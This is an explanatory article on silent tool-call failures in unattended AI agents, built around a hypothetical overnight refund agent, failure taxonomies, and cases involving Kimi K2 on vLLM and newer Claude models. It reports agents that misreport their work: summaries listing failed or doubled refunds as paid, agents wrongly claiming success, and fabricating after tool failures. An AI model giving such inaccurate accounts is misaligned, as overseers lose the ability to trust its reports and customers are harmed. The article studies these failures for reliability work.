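# Tool-call consistency and the safety of AI agents that run unattended

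## What a tool call is and how it can fail without an error

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. The model only produces text. To look up a payment, send an email or delete a file, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software then carries out the request. A single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and many agents now do such jobs unattended. Whether they can do so safely depends in part on how consistent their tool calls are, which can mean two different things, and on what happens when a call fails without an error.

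Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between a model and an application. The developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model generates requests for them. The harness is the code around the model that runs the requests and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses the same word for the core loop and execution logic of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The tool schema is a machine-readable description of a tool that gives its name, its parameters and the type of value each parameter permits. The model never receives the tool's code, as Anthropic points out, so it has only the schema and the returned results to work from.

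### An agent that issues refunds overnight

Suppose an online shop runs an agent every night at two o'clock. Its instructions are to check the day's payments for customers whom the shop charged twice for the same order, and to refund the extra charge. It has tools for listing charges, orders and bank disputes, and one tool that moves money. This is an ordinary job, and OpenAI's *Function calling* lists issuing refunds among the things a developer might let a model do. The schema below is shortened from the parameters in *Create a refund*, a reference page for the payment company Stripe's programming interface (API). An API is the set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs.

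```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a charge.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "integer",
                 "description": "In cents. Omit for a full refund."},
      "reason": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["duplicate", "fraudulent",
                          "requested_by_customer"]}
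    },
    "required": ["charge"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named fields and their values. The amount has to be a whole number, the reason has to be one of the three listed strings, and only the identifier of the charge is compulsory. On the night in question the shop has charged one customer $40 twice for one order, and the two charges have the identifiers `ch_101` and `ch_102`. A correct call looks like this:

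```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "charge": "ch_102",
    "amount": 4000,
    "reason": "duplicate"
  }
}
```

The amount is 4000 because Stripe counts in the smallest unit of the currency. If the caller gives `fraudulent` as the reason, Stripe also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

### The path of one call

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers. Before the model can produce the refund call, the instructions, the schemas and the history of the run have to become one sequence of tokens. The serving layer, the software that turns a conversation into model input and model output into an API response, does this with a chat template. The template writes out the messages, tools and earlier calls in a fixed order, with marker tokens between them. Models use different markers, even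 when they were fine-tuned from the same base model, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. OpenAI puts the tool schemas into the system message, the opening block of instructions, in a syntax that its models were trained on. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*, a guide to one of the company's open models, shows the finished text, in which the developer's JSON has become a compact declaration with its own markers. The text that the model reads can therefore look quite different from the schema that the developer wrote.

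The model then generates its reply one token at a time. If the reply includes a refund, it contains a marker that opens a tool call, the function name and arguments, and a closing marker. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "crude in-band signalling" because the call travels in the same stream as ordinary prose. Unless the serving layer blocks tokens that would break the schema, a technique known as constrained decoding, the call's format depends on the model following a learned convention. The arguments also don't have to appear in the input. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the user asks for the temperature in Paris, and the model's call specifies "Paris, France" and degrees Celsius. The model inferred the country and the unit correctly there, but the refund agent makes the same kind of inference when it settles on an amount or a reason.

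Next, a parser searches the output for the markers and extracts the name and arguments. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, part of the manual for an open-source serving program, explains that in automatic mode the model's output is unconstrained and the parser extracts what it can, so arguments may be malformed or break the schema. The programmer decides what happens when the parser finds nothing. In Google's sample code, the parser is a regular expression, a text-search pattern. If the pattern matches no complete call, the parser returns an empty list, and the next line runs tools only if the list is not empty. The program therefore ignores a call that lacks its closing marker and raises no error.

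If the parser does find a call, the harness can check it against the schema before running the function. For the refund agent, running the function sends the payment company a request that moves money. A change like this outside the model is called a side effect. The harness then adds the payment company's answer to the history, with an identifier that links it to the call, and runs the whole history through the template again. The model receives the answer as text, which may be JSON, an error code or a plain sentence, and the agent's understanding of it depends only on how the model reads that text.

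The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. Bolin describes this message as the signal that ends the turn and returns control to the user. A harness can therefore easily treat a lost call as a finished job, since in both cases it receives text with no call in it. Anthropic's interface helps by attaching a stop reason to each reply, which distinguishes a completed answer from one cut off by the length limit, but the developer has to write the code that checks it.

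### Two meanings of consistency

When developers ask for consistent tool calls, they may mean that every call conforms to the interface, meaning that the parser can read it and its names and types match the schema. An agent's format reliability is the share of its attempted calls that meet this standard. Developers may also mean that the agent behaves the same way each time it does the same task, which is run-to-run consistency. There are several ways to measure run-to-run consistency, some comparing the calls and others comparing their outcomes.

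The refund agent can have either property without the other. Suppose the shop restores the same day's data and runs the agent on it three times. In one run, the agent refunds `ch_102` as a duplicate. In another, it refunds `ch_101` instead, and the customer gets the same $40 back. In the third, it refunds `ch_102` with the reason `fraudulent`, and a customer who did nothing wrong can no longer pay with that card. All three calls parse and match the schema, so format reliability is perfect, but the agent's conduct varies from harmless to damaging. Such variation is unsurprising, because the serving layer ordinarily samples each token from a range of likely ones, and a small difference early in a run changes the history from which the model generates every later call.

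Suppose instead that the agent writes the amount as the string "$40.00" in all three runs. The runs are identical, but the schema requires an integer, so every call is invalid and the harness rejects it. This defect is much easier to deal with than the previous one, because a single test run would expose it and a clearer description of the parameter might fix it.

An agent can have both properties and still be wrong. For example, an agent that sends `"amount": 40` every night refunds 40 cents each time instead of the $40 it owes.

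### Loud and silent failures

If the agent had left out the charge identifier, a harness that checks calls would have detected the omission. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness then returns a result with an error flag and a message about the missing parameter, and the model typically tries two or three more times, with corrections, before it gives up and apologises to the user. The payment service, Stripe, also returns an error if a caller tries to refund a charge that has already been refunded in full, or to refund more than the amount remaining. These are loud failures, in which the step does not succeed and the model or a person is notified.

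Definitions of silent failure vary in breadth. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) sets three conditions: the call appears to succeed, the returned information is incomplete or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately discloses the shortfall to the agent or the user. Its example is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) applies the term to any response that the API marks as successful but that doesn't answer what the agent asked, for instance because the API ignored a misnamed filter.

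Both definitions place the failure in the tool's output. The 40-cent refund fits neither, because the service did exactly what the call requested and reported it in full. For an agent that acts on the world, it is more useful to define a silent failure as any step that did not do what the person asked but produced no error or alarm. This wider definition covers faults in the model, the parser and the harness as well as in the tool.

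Whether a mistake produces an error can depend on details unrelated to how serious it is. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes a merchant who accidentally sends the same refund request twice. If the request is for the full charge, the server rejects the second copy because refunds cannot exceed what the customer paid. If it is for $25 out of $100, the server processes both copies without an error, and the customer receives $50.

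The refund agent can format a call incorrectly, pass the wrong arguments, make calls in the wrong order, or misread a result, all without triggering an error.

- The model writes the refund call in the middle of an ordinary sentence, without the marker that opens a tool call, and the harness treats the text as a final answer and ends the run with the customer still $40 short.
- The model gives the amount as 40 instead of 4000, and the service pays out 40 cents and reports success.
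- The agent issues the refund before it looks up open disputes, and a customer who paid by bank debit and has already complained to the bank receives the money twice.
- The refund comes back with the status `requires_action`, which means that the customer must still supply bank details, and the agent's morning summary lists it as paid.

All four cases are plausible. Gruppetta's *3. How can words turn into actions?* explains that the harness acts on the parts of a reply that the interface marks as tool requests, so JSON in a text reply triggers nothing. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes both the risk of a double refund on bank debits and the `requires_action` status. A schema check would stop none of the four, because the call in the middle of a sentence never reaches the check and the other calls are valid.

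*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) says that people or programs using an agent's output can recover from an openly reported failure, but not from a silent fabrication. That is slightly too strong for silent failures in general, since the shop can still correct a 40-cent refund once somebody notices it, but nothing prompts anybody to look.

### What changes when nobody reviews the actions

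An agent runs unattended when its actions take effect without a person reviewing them first. If it sends a payment at 2 a.m. and an employee reads the log at 9 a.m., the run still counts as unattended, because the payment went out before the review.

The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human able to deny tool calls should always be in the loop. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* applies this to a refund agent. Code outside the model pauses the agent whenever it tries to create a refund and asks a person for final approval. A reviewer who can see the order has a fair chance of spotting a 40-cent refund or the word `fraudulent`. Approval does less against the other failures, because a call that the parser never found is not sent for approval, and the agent misreads a result only after the reviewer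 has approved the call. Running unattended therefore removes a safeguard that mostly protects against wrong arguments and, if the reviewer knows about the dispute, against acting too soon.

The loop can often deal with a loud failure by itself, since the error message goes back to the model and the model can try again. A silent failure produces no error message, so the shop has to learn of the mistake from the trace (the recorded sequence of calls, results and messages), its accounts or an angry customer. The agent's closing message is unreliable evidence of a mistake, because the model generates it from the same history that it may have misread.

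The mistake may be hard to undo by the time it is discovered. Stripe lets a shop cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in its web dashboard, so the agent could not cancel its own refund even if a later step revealed the error. Other failures appear long after the run is over. A bank can take up to 30 days to return a refund it could not process. Stripe then sends a notification, but someone must have written software to receive it.

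The payment service limits refunds even when no one is watching. Total refunds on a charge cannot exceed the original payment, and the money can go only to the payment method the customer used. This caps the loss on each charge but not the number of charges affected. A person who approves refunds one at a time can catch the 40-cent error on the first customer and stop the run, whereas an unattended agent can repeat it for every customer on the night's list.

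## How researchers classify agent failures, and how many involve tool calls

A shop that lets an agent issue refunds overnight needs to know how often agents fail because of their tool calls rather than poor planning or a broken payment service. Several research groups have sorted agent failures by cause, but they studied different agents, counted failures differently, and did not arrive at a common figure. Agents' misuse of tools accounts for 15% of the failures in one collection of public bug reports, while a study of benchmark runs has no category for malformed calls.

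### The main taxonomies

In *ToolScan*, Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) classified errors in the tool calls themselves. An agent may make too few calls to finish the task, or repeat the same call needlessly. It may invent a function name or an argument name, give an argument the wrong type or value, or write its output in the wrong format. The researchers tested 13 models on 150 queries about subjects such as films, patents and travel. The test harness returned feedback on errors in format, names and types so that the model could correct them. For each type of error, a model's score on a query was 1 − e/N, where e is the number of calls with that error and N is the maximum number of steps.

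A score of 1.00 means the error never occurred. GPT-4, the most successful model, scored 1.00 on format and 0.84 on making enough calls, while GPT-4o scored 0.94 and 0.59. The least successful, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 0.10 on format. All of these models are now obsolete, but even in 2024 the best of them rarely got the format wrong and more often made too few calls to finish the job.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, examined 142 failed runs in which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 handled flight bookings, retail orders, files, customer-service data and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks, such as finding a reservation or judging whether the airline's rules allow a change, and labelled each run by the first subtask that failed. They did not count mistakes that the agent corrected and that did not affect the outcome. Their six categories are failing to find necessary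 information, losing track of the current state, mishandling a tool's output, breaking one of the business's rules, departing from the user's instructions, and running out of turns or tokens.

Their breakdown for GPT-4.1 covers 53 failures. In 14 of them, the largest group, the agent received the right data from a tool but used it incorrectly, for example when comparing prices or calculating an average. The model consistently got such operations right when the researchers gave it only the relevant data, so they attribute the errors to the clutter of instructions and earlier results in the agent's input.

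Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, collected 397 records of failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. They sorted these into 65 types and also classified them by responsibility. A failure is agentic if the agent could have avoided it, non-agentic if the cause lay outside the agent, and mixed if both contributed. In their example, a failed tool call is agentic if the agent invented an argument and non-agentic if the request was valid but the service was down. It may be mixed if the service returned a malformed response and the agent didn't check it.

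The visible error may also come well after its cause. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of error compiled from 55 studies and notes whether each arises during planning, execution or either phase. It lists API invocation errors under either phase, since a faulty plan can cause a call to fail. It does not include counts of incidents.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, wrote each of ten failure modes as a condition that a faulty trace violates. They convert the trace into a graph of steps, with a note of each step's purpose, and then check the graph against each condition. An "action mismatch", for example, occurs under this condition:

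```
there is an action at step t such that
not aligned(purpose[t-1], action[t], tool[t], arguments[t])
```

The function `aligned` uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether an action serves the purpose of the step before it. If the refund agent decides to return a duplicate payment but then gives the reason as `fraudulent`, the judge should find a mismatch, even though the call matches the schema. The judge could still approve an amount of 40 if it lacked the information that the payment company counts in cents.

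Bi and colleagues tested the method on 303 traces into which they had inserted failures. Without access to the correct solutions, it located the exact faulty step in 30% to 35% of traces and identified the type of failure in 44% to 46%. This was far more accurate than asking a model to judge the whole trace at once, but not accurate enough to count failures reliably. The dataset also cannot show which failures are common, because the researchers inserted each type about equally often.

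The best-known scheme for systems with several agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, with six human annotators, from the traces of seven systems on more than 200 tasks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an early version of the data put 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in these groups, respectively. None of the 14 modes is specific to tool calls. When Li and colleagues mapped their own failure types onto MAST, 63% of their GitHub records had no counterpart in it.

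The table groups the categories from five schemes under four headings. "Format" covers calls that a parser cannot read or that break the schema, and "arguments" covers valid calls with the wrong values. The fit is approximate, especially for the more general categories.

| Scheme | Format | Arguments | Order and number of calls | Reading of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokane and colleagues: scores for GPT-4 | Invalid format 1.00; function name 0.94; argument name 0.94; argument type 0.93 | Argument value 0.94 | Too few calls 0.84; repeated calls 1.00 | No category |
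| Song and colleagues: 53 failures of GPT-4.1 | No category | No category | Necessary information not found: 13 | Tool output mishandled: 14 |
| Li and colleagues: records from papers + GitHub | Input formatting: 0 + 65; some tool misuse | Tool misuse: 11 + 178 | Planning failure: 32 + 8 | Perception interpretation: 34 + 12 |
| Bi and colleagues: no natural counts | Invocation issue | Invocation issue; action mismatch | Step loop; premature termination | Context miss; wrong context |
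| Cemri and colleagues: no counts for tool calls | No category | No category | Step repetition; premature termination | Incorrect verification |

The other 26 failures of GPT-4.1 in the study by Song and colleagues fit none of the four headings neatly. In 12 the agent ran out of turns or tokens, in seven it departed from the user's instructions, in four it broke a business rule, and in three it lost track of its state. Some of these failures also involved wrong arguments. For example, one agent created a file as the user asked but filled it with its own version of the content, which the researchers classed as a failure to follow instructions.

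### What the GitHub counts mean

In Li and colleagues' counts, the number before the plus sign is for research papers and the number after it is for GitHub. Tool misuse makes up 2.8% of the records from papers and 14.9% of those from GitHub. Failures of external tools and APIs make up 2.8% of the paper records (11) and 26.3% of the GitHub records (315). Input formatting has no records from papers and 65 from GitHub (5.4%).

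Li and colleagues class a wrong argument written by the agent as tool misuse, but they place input formatting among the non-agentic failures. The 65 records are therefore not a count of models writing bad calls, and these figures do not show that malformed calls are common in practice. The literature does cover such calls. Kokane and colleagues gave call format a category in 2024, and *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of planning with large sets of tools, reports format errors separately from planning failures.

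The two collections also differ in which failures they reveal, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the counts as failure rates for deployed agents. They searched GitHub for words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash". Programmers also have more reason to report a fault that stops their software than a poor decision in the middle of a run. The 1,196 records come from only 467 bug reports and proposed code changes, 301 of which supplied more than one record.

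### Why the shares disagree

Suppose the refund agent first gives the amount as the string "$40.00". The harness rejects the call, so the agent corrects the amount to 4000 and refunds a customer who paid by bank debit. It looks up open disputes only after issuing the refund. The customer has already complained to the bank and so gets the money twice, but the agent's morning summary lists the refund as a success.

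The agent's costly mistake was sending the refund before checking for disputes. *SING* (2026), a study of how agents find tools, would classify this as a tool-use error, a category that includes wrong call order and missing prerequisite calls. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) classifies illogical ordering and missing prerequisites as logic errors in planning. Song and colleagues would probably call the mistake an exploration failure, because the agent had not gathered the information it needed before acting.

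*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) used a language model to classify every failed run from four models, and the most common failure was incorrect tool sequence. A study that counts such ordering mistakes as planning failures could report far fewer tool-call failures than one that counts them as tool-use failures.

Kokane and colleagues would also count the rejected "$40.00" as a wrong argument type, even though the agent corrected it at once, whereas Song and colleagues would leave it out. Leaving out corrected errors may be why they have no format category, since a capable model can often fix a rejected call.

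When a run contains several mistakes, researchers also have to decide which one to blame. *SING* assigns each failed run a single label for its earliest root cause. Bi and colleagues choose the mistake that best explains the bad outcome, since a capable agent may repair an earlier one. On a dataset whose annotators had generally marked the first mistake, many of their method's answers with GPT-5.1 were later steps in the same chain of errors.

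Other researchers allow several labels per run. *ToolMath* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has separate labels for errors in planning, in arguments and in the use of results, and one failed run can receive all of them. The double refund might then count once for the missing check and again for the agent's failure to report the dispute it eventually found. In work with IBM, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They found an average of 2.6 failure modes per trace for Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. If a study pooled those labels, a trace from GPT-OSS-120B would count, on average, about twice as much as one from Gemini-3-Flash.

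The distribution of failures also depends on the models and tools studied. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) covers small models that often failed to start using tools. In about 68% of the sampled cases they replied in ordinary prose instead of making a call, and in about 32% they made a malformed call. *MASLab* (2025) attributes 22% to 57% of one multi-agent system's errors to format, depending on the dataset, but its example is a model asked to list a set number of agents to recruit, not a tool call. Among the GPT-4.1 runs that Song and colleagues studied, missing information caused ten of the 11 failures with medical records and none of the 11 with retail orders, so the tools can change the distribution even when the model stays the same. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, the largest category is continuing unproductively after a tool error, at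 48.6% of failed runs.

Annotators may disagree even when they use the same scheme. In the pilot round by Li and colleagues, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they tightened the definitions, a second annotator labeled the type of failure in 150 GitHub records, and agreement with the original labels was 0.65.

### How many failures involve tool calls

About 15% of the failures recorded on GitHub involved an agent misusing a tool. Including failures of external tools and APIs raises the share to 41%, but the agent's call may have been correct in those additional cases. Of the 771 GitHub records in which an agent was carrying out an action mid-run, 61% had causes outside the agent. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of these records and found a visible fix for ten of the failures with outside causes. Programmers had made all ten fixes outside the agent.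 Better tool calls would probably have done little to prevent such failures.

In the benchmark runs studied by Song and colleagues, more of the failures involve finding and using information. Mishandled results account for 26% of GPT-4.1's failures and missing information for another 25%. About half of the model's failures therefore involve tool calls in a broad sense, although none is labelled as a badly written call.

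Agents' misuse of tools causes an estimated one in seven of the failures reported on GitHub. In benchmarks, the share rises to around half if it includes missing lookups and misread results. Malformed calls alone seem to cause a small share of failures in capable models and a larger share in small models. No study supports an exact division between tool-use failures and planning failures, because a call made in the wrong order can reasonably count as either. The GitHub searches ended in August 2025, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so today's agents may have a different mix of failures.

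Pooling the studies would not give a more exact figure. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (*Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026) merged more than 60 categories from 27 papers into six clusters, and acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. They group invented function names with incorrect numbers of function calls because they regard both as failures to identify the right tool. These are very different problems for an unattended agent, because a schema check can catch an invented name, but an agent that makes too few calls may leave customers without refunds without triggering an alert.

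### Why silent failures are undercounted

None of these taxonomies shows how many failures occurred without an error or alarm. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* treats silent failures as a separate group outside MAST, but almost any type of failure can be silent. For instance, MAST's "incorrect verification" includes agents that wrongly report success. Cemri and colleagues found this mode in nearly all the IT traces they examined, and they advise requiring outside evidence before marking a problem as solved.

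Silent failures can be recorded under a different label. In the medical runs studied by Song and colleagues, the tool returned only part of a patient's records by default. Agents often did not realise this and carried on with incomplete information, and the researchers counted these cases as failures to find information. They also left out errors that agents had corrected, many of which would have produced error messages. Silent failures therefore probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, but that share cannot be measured from the labels.

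Many other silent failures never enter the data, because researchers can't classify a failure unless they know the run failed. A benchmark has a known correct result, so it can expose a silent mistake, but only if its check covers the part that went wrong. If it checks only the final answer, an agent can pass even after sending an unwanted email.

A failure appears on GitHub only if somebody notices it and reports it. If the refund agent pays customers 40 cents instead of $40 and nobody complains, the shop has no reason to file a bug report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot distinguish an unreported failure from one that never happened.

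## How a correct call is lost between the model and the tool

Some unreported failures happen in the software around the model. A fault in the chat template can keep a capable model from making a call, and a fault in the parser can discard a call that the model wrote correctly. Either way, the agent may stop early and appear to have finished. In one such case, which engineers traced in detail, an open model made about a fifth as many calls on one serving program as on its developer's own service. In a second case, from July 2026, newer Claude models wrote the right call but added fields that the tool doesn't have.

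### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also sells access through its own service and has a 4,000-request test for checking whether other services run the model properly. Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services returned tool calls for 1,286 and 1,301 of these requests, and every call matched its schema. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the results of running the test on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. vLLM returned tool calls for 248 requests, and only 218 of those were valid.

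Hardly any of the missing calls showed up as errors. The vLLM run produced 30 schema errors, but it returned 3,705 replies with the stop reason for a finished answer, 1,026 more than Moonshot's standard service did.

The main fault was at the end of the prompt. A correct Kimi prompt ends with a marker, the word "assistant" and a second marker, which together open the model's turn. vLLM left these out, so the prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model carried on the conversation in plain prose instead of producing a structured reply. The setting `add_generation_prompt` adds the missing text. Moonshot's code accepted this setting through `**kwargs`, Python's catch-all for extra parameters, instead of listing it by name. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a function lists by name, so it dropped this one without an error.

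The programmer found the fault by building the full prompt with Moonshot's code, instead of having vLLM apply the template, and sending the finished text to a more basic interface of the same server. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then listed the setting by name in the model's configuration.

A second fault affected conversations that already contained a tool call. When a model calls a tool without writing any prose, the text of its message is an empty string. vLLM converted that empty string into a list with one empty item, but Moonshot's template expected a string and printed the list as it stood. In the history, the marker that opens the model's turn should come directly before the marker that opens its tool calls. The model instead received this between the two:

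```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

The refund agent could run into this on its second step, because by then the history includes its request for the day's charges. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

The last fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, which gives the function's name and a number. vLLM extracted the name with code equivalent to this:

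```python
function_id.split('.')[1].split(':')[0]
```

The code splits the identifier at the full stop, takes the second piece (`search:2`), and keeps the part before the colon. The model sometimes wrote only `search:2`, which has no full stop and therefore no second piece. Python then raised an error, and vLLM discarded the whole call, even though the function name and the arguments were correct.

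Moonshot's engineers explained that the model was copying identifiers from its history. If earlier calls have identifiers such as `search:0`, the model tends to write new ones in the same style. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the page that describes the test, adds that Moonshot's service had itself generated identifiers of the shorter kind. A customer who started a conversation there and continued it on another service could therefore have brought the shorter identifiers with them and caused the same problem.

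After the fixes, vLLM returned tool calls for 1,325 requests. Of these, 1,007 were valid and 318 had schema errors, according to both the results table in the vLLM post and Moonshot's page. The post's text gives 971 and 316, perhaps from a different run. At least some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that appeared only in the history. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM then lacked for this model.

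Schema errors rose from 30 to 318 as the deployment improved, because many calls that had been missing now reached the schema check. Someone who watched only that number would have concluded that the fixes had made things worse. The completion rate would not have shown the improvement either. According to the post, 3,997 of 4,000 requests (99.925%) completed after the fixes, and the replies in the first run also add up to 3,997.

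### How Moonshot compares providers

Moonshot's test, the K2 Vendor Verifier, produces two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of replies with tool calls that pass validation. The other score measures whether the provider's copy of the model calls tools at the same moments as Moonshot's own service. For each request, the test compares the two stop reasons:

- Precision is the share of the provider's calls on requests where Moonshot's service also made a call.
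- Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls on requests where the provider also made one.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The percentages imply that, after the fixes to vLLM, both services made a call on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on 239 and Moonshot alone on 188. Measured against Moonshot, vLLM therefore has a precision of 82%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of 83.6%.

An F1 of 83.6% is about as high as this model can score. Because sampling is random, even Moonshot's own service averaged 84% over several runs and fell as low as 82.7%. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80%. The test can detect hundreds of lost calls but probably not a few dozen. It also treats Moonshot's decisions as correct, and F1 doesn't measure which tool the model called or with what arguments.

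Both scores are necessary because schema accuracy alone makes the broken deployment look better than the fixed one. In the first vLLM run, 218 of the 248 replies with calls were valid, a schema accuracy of 88%, compared with 76% after the fixes. Schema accuracy covers only replies that contain calls, so missing calls don't lower it.

These are some of Moonshot's results for the same version of Kimi K2 in November 2025:

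| Service | Replies with tool calls | Valid | Schema accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

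Groq's calls were all valid, but it made 18% fewer than Moonshot. Nebius made about half as many. Of the 14 outside services and serving programs on the full list, six had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. Scores this close suggest a common cause, most likely a lack of constrained decoding, which Moonshot urges vendors to add.

Moonshot competes with most of these companies, so it has an interest in showing that its own service is the most reliable. But the test is easier to trust because the code and half of the requests are public, and EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, includes a version that anyone can run against a provider. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* also cites an outside evaluation by Andon Labs as confirming that the official service calls tools much better.

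Moonshot later widened the test. The announcement, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, describes differences between providers as widespread. Many of the complaints about poor benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, so the test now checks those first. It also covers images and very long outputs. Moonshot worries that users cannot tell a weakness of the model from a mistake by the company that runs it. Any of the failure studies that reached an open model through an outside provider may likewise blame the model for calls that the provider lost.

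### Invented fields in newer Claude models

In the second case, the template and parser apparently worked and the model itself added the fault. Ronacher investigated a bug report about Pi, an open-source programming agent. Its edit tool takes a file path and a list of edits, each with the text to replace and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes sent edits like this one:

```json
{
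  "oldText": "...",
  "newText": "...",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

The schema has no field called `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected the call and asked the model to try again. Other calls contained `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` or `oldText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte. None of Anthropic's older models showed the problem, and neither did the models for OpenAI's Codex that Ronacher could test.

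Ronacher could reproduce the fault only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. A fresh request to edit a file did not trigger it. When Ronacher continued Baudis's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and strict mode, Anthropic's option for enforcing a schema, eliminated the failures. The 20% comes from one long session with one tool, so it is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.8 makes this mistake in general.

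Ronacher hypothesizes that the cause is training, because Anthropic probably trains its recent models partly inside Claude Code, its own programming agent, or something very similar. Claude Code accepts several names for the same parameter, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken characters and removes unknown fields, mostly without reporting it. If a model learns by trial and error in such a tolerant program, a slightly malformed call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage the mistake.

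The hypothesis also explains why the invented field names vary. Claude Code's edit tool takes the old text, the new text and an optional `replace_all` as a flat list of parameters. Ronacher suggests that the model learned to add one more optional field after the new text. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. The invented fields appear just after a long block of file text, where the model must either close the object or add another field.

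Much of this fits, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how the company trains its models. The position of the error also allows for a simpler explanation, which is that long passages of code inside a nested structure are hard to write correctly. trungutt (2026), a contributor to Docker's agent, reported in *fix: repair malformed JSON in edit_file tool call arguments* that 11 of 53 edit calls, or 21%, had broken JSON, typically with one bracket too many. The contributor blamed the brackets and escape characters in the files, which can make a model miscount open brackets. That difficulty would not explain why only the newer Claude models invented fields, and the training hypothesis does not obviously explain why removing earlier reasoning halved the failures.

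A fairly easy experiment could help separate the two explanations. It would continue the same session twice, once with a flat edit tool that has unfamiliar parameter names and once with a nested tool that uses Claude Code's names. If nesting is the problem, the flat tool should work even with unfamiliar parameter names. Ronacher published no such comparison.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to Ronacher's report. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published in April, attributes complaints about worse responses to three changes in its products. Those changes don't explain failures in July in another company's harness, because they had not affected Anthropic's API and Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. No one seems to have repeated Ronacher's experiment on later models. Ronacher left out the Fable models because Anthropic's safety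 classifiers might have switched the session to Opus without notice.

Malformed values were still reaching Claude Code in August. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.228~v2.1.229 Major Updates* (2026), Anthropic fixed a crash that occurred when a tool call gave a file path or command that wasn't a string. The crash recurred when the user resumed the affected session. The release note does not identify the models involved, so it supports only the claim that calls with wrong types were common enough to need a fix.

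### Corrupted call markers in Claude Code

Claude Code users also reported calls that the harness could not recognise. edhiblemeer's *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls* reports that the word that opens a call was replaced by an unrelated one, such as "count" or "court", and the arguments appeared in the chat as ordinary text. The connection to the tools was working normally, and the model continued as if every call had succeeded. The user saw this in hours-long sessions with Japanese text on Windows, and found a bug report with similar conditions.

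Once the fault started, it did not stop by itself. The corrupted calls stayed in the history, and the model imitated them, much as Kimi K2 imitated the short identifiers. Going back to a point before the first bad call fixed the session, and so did replacing the history with a summary. Restarting with the saved history brought the fault back, and an unattended agent would restart this way if it automatically resumed after a crash.

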